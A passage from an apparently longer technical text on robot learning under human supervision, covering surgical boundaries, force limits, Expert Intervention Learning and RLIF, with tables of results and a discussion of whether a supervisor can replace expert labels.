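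Surgeons already use such boundaries when they replace joints. The Mako robot holds a saw or burr with the surgeon and resists movement outside the volume of bone in the surgical plan. This works because bone is rigid, so a scan taken before the operation still shows its shape, and cameras can track it using markers fixed to the bone. A gallbladder has no fixed shape, so a region drawn around the main bile duct becomes wrong as soon as an instrument pulls the tissue.

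A force limit doesn't require a map, but someone has to choose its value. A pull that is harmless on the gallbladder wall may tear a small vein, even though the sensor measures the same force in both cases. Joint and speed limits are easier to set because they depend mainly on the robot. They can keep an arm from straining the abdominal wall or moving too fast, but they don't account for the tissue being operated on.

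None of these limits expresses the most important rule in a gallbladder removal, which is to avoid cutting the main bile duct. Cutting the wrong tube can take the same force, speed and joint angles as cutting the right one. A forbidden region could express the rule, but only if a program or a surgeon had already identified the duct. If the program used the same images as the policy, a layer of fat or blood could mislead both.

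### What a stop can teach

The moment when a person intervenes contains information even if their actions are poor. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, assume that a supervisor leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough and steps in as soon as it isn't. Their learner gives every action a cost score Q(s, a) and chooses the action with the lowest. Training adjusts the scores to satisfy three rules:

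- While the person leaves the robot alone, its actions should score 0 or less.
- Just before an intervention, its actions should score more than 0.
- During the intervention, the person's action should score lower than every alternative.

If the person accepted an action, a score of 0.3 for that action adds 0.3 to the training error, and a score of −0.5 adds nothing. Human-gated DAgger uses only the third rule, so it can learn recovery without learning to avoid the states that require it. In an example by Spencer and colleagues, a robot that first turns left always reaches a state where the person must take over. A robot trained with Human-gated DAgger can learn to copy the recovery perfectly and still turn left every time.

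The test used a car one tenth of normal size, which had to take a sharp right turn indoors by choosing among 64 short manoeuvres. The program marked the last 15 steps (about 3 metres) before each intervention as bad. The table shows how many samples each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how jerky its steering was at the end of training.

| Method | Samples from the expert | All samples | Jerkiness |
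|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert intervention learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Cloning steered smoothly but never learned to avoid collisions. Human-gated DAgger learned to avoid them fastest but weaved, probably because most of its data came from abrupt recoveries. The extra rules therefore improved the driving on the real car but did not speed up learning. In simulation, the new method also needed the least data. The real-car test covered one corner and one expert, who took care to be consistent. In another simulation, where the expert's judgement was inconsistent, the new method started well but stopped improving too early.

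Spencer and colleagues also proved that a learner whose only feedback comes from an emergency-stop button can, given enough rounds, come close to the best available policy for avoiding stops. But the button marks only whether behaviour was acceptable, so each signal carries little information. A label that picks one of 64 equally likely manoeuvres carries 6 bits, while a yes-or-no signal carries at most 1. If the supervisor stops the robot on 1 percent of steps, the average falls to about 0.08 bits per step. The learner therefore has to try more actions, and each failed attempt brings it close to an accident.

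*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats the intervention as a penalty. The step just before it earns a reward of −1, every other step earns 0, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize the total. Training also penalizes earlier actions, but less. If each step of delay reduces the penalty by 1 percent, an action 20 steps before the intervention counts as −0.82.

RLIF suits supervisors who react late. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a learner that copies the driver learns to do the same, while RLIF can learn to avoid the situation. In Tempe, the operator's only action before the impact was to steer left 0.02 seconds beforehand, which would have been nearly useless as a label for a learner to copy.

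Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation with experts ranging from very poor to excellent. The table gives average final scores, where 100 is the score of a good reference policy.

| Task | RLIF, well-timed | RLIF, random timing | Human-gated DAgger | DAgger | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand turning a pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 40.9 | 54.1 |
| Two-legged walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 30.3 | 44.5 |
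| One-legged hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 42.9 | 64.8 |

Well-timed interventions gave the best result on every task, and the advantage over DAgger was largest with the worst experts. However, the simulated supervisor could judge actions much better than it could choose them. A program used a separate estimate of value to compare the expert's action with the learner's, and usually stepped in when the expert's was clearly better. RLIF did worse when this estimate was less accurate. The hopper reached 90.9 even with random timing, which suggests that much of its result came from reinforcement learning and the stored data, not from the supervisor's judgement.

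With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance. It succeeded in every test after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 percent success after seven rounds. In both tasks, the robot can start again after a mistake.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that running an unfinished policy loses some of imitation learning's appeal. They suggest that expert oversight, such as a safety driver, might make this safer, but leave the dangers of exploration to future work. Those dangers are hard to avoid because the learner gets a penalty only after it does something that makes a person intervene.

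Both methods also depend on what the supervisor notices. If a learner had trained on the Tempe drive by either method, the operator's failure to act would have counted as approval of nearly everything up to the impact. A robot that stands still may never trigger a stop, so the supervisor has to penalize idleness as well as danger.

### Whether a supervisor can replace the expert

A supervisor makes it safer for a learner to visit new states. Those states still have no labels, but a supervisor can reduce the number that an expert must label. If it stops a surgical robot 100 times, and a surgeon labels only the states in the two seconds before each stop, that is 1,000 labels at 5 decisions a second. At 10 seconds each, they take just under three hours, compared with 50 hours for labelling every state in one hour of surgery.

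An automatic guard's commands are poor substitutes for these labels, because a barrier function makes only the smallest change needed to keep the machine within its limits, and a good driver does more. A learner that copied the guard in the lorry example would hold its speed until 45 metres and then brake harder and harder, while most drivers would ease off much earlier.

A strict supervisor also keeps the learner out of the situations that DAgger needs it to learn from. Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated expert intervened and found that a moderate level worked best. An expert who intervened at the slightest fault had to supply more samples because the learner made too few mistakes to learn from, while one who almost never intervened taught it too little. However, they tested this on a simulated car, where a late intervention could not injure anyone.

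States missing from the training data matter less if the guard stays on after training. If a guard always stops a car from drifting more than 30 centimetres off centre, the policy doesn't need training in how to recover from a drift of 50 centimetres. It must still drive well near the limit, where the guard will often interfere. If engineers later remove or loosen the guard, or if its sensors fail, the policy enters states it wasn't trained on.

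A guard based on force or distance gives no warning when a robot is about to cut the wrong duct, and a surgeon watching the screen may react too late. The robot could instead pause before every irreversible act and wait for the surgeon to approve it. In the gallbladder procedure of Hansen and colleagues, the surgeon would have to give eight approvals, for six clips and two cuts. Pausing removes the time pressure, but each approval is still an expert query, because only someone who can identify the duct can answer it.
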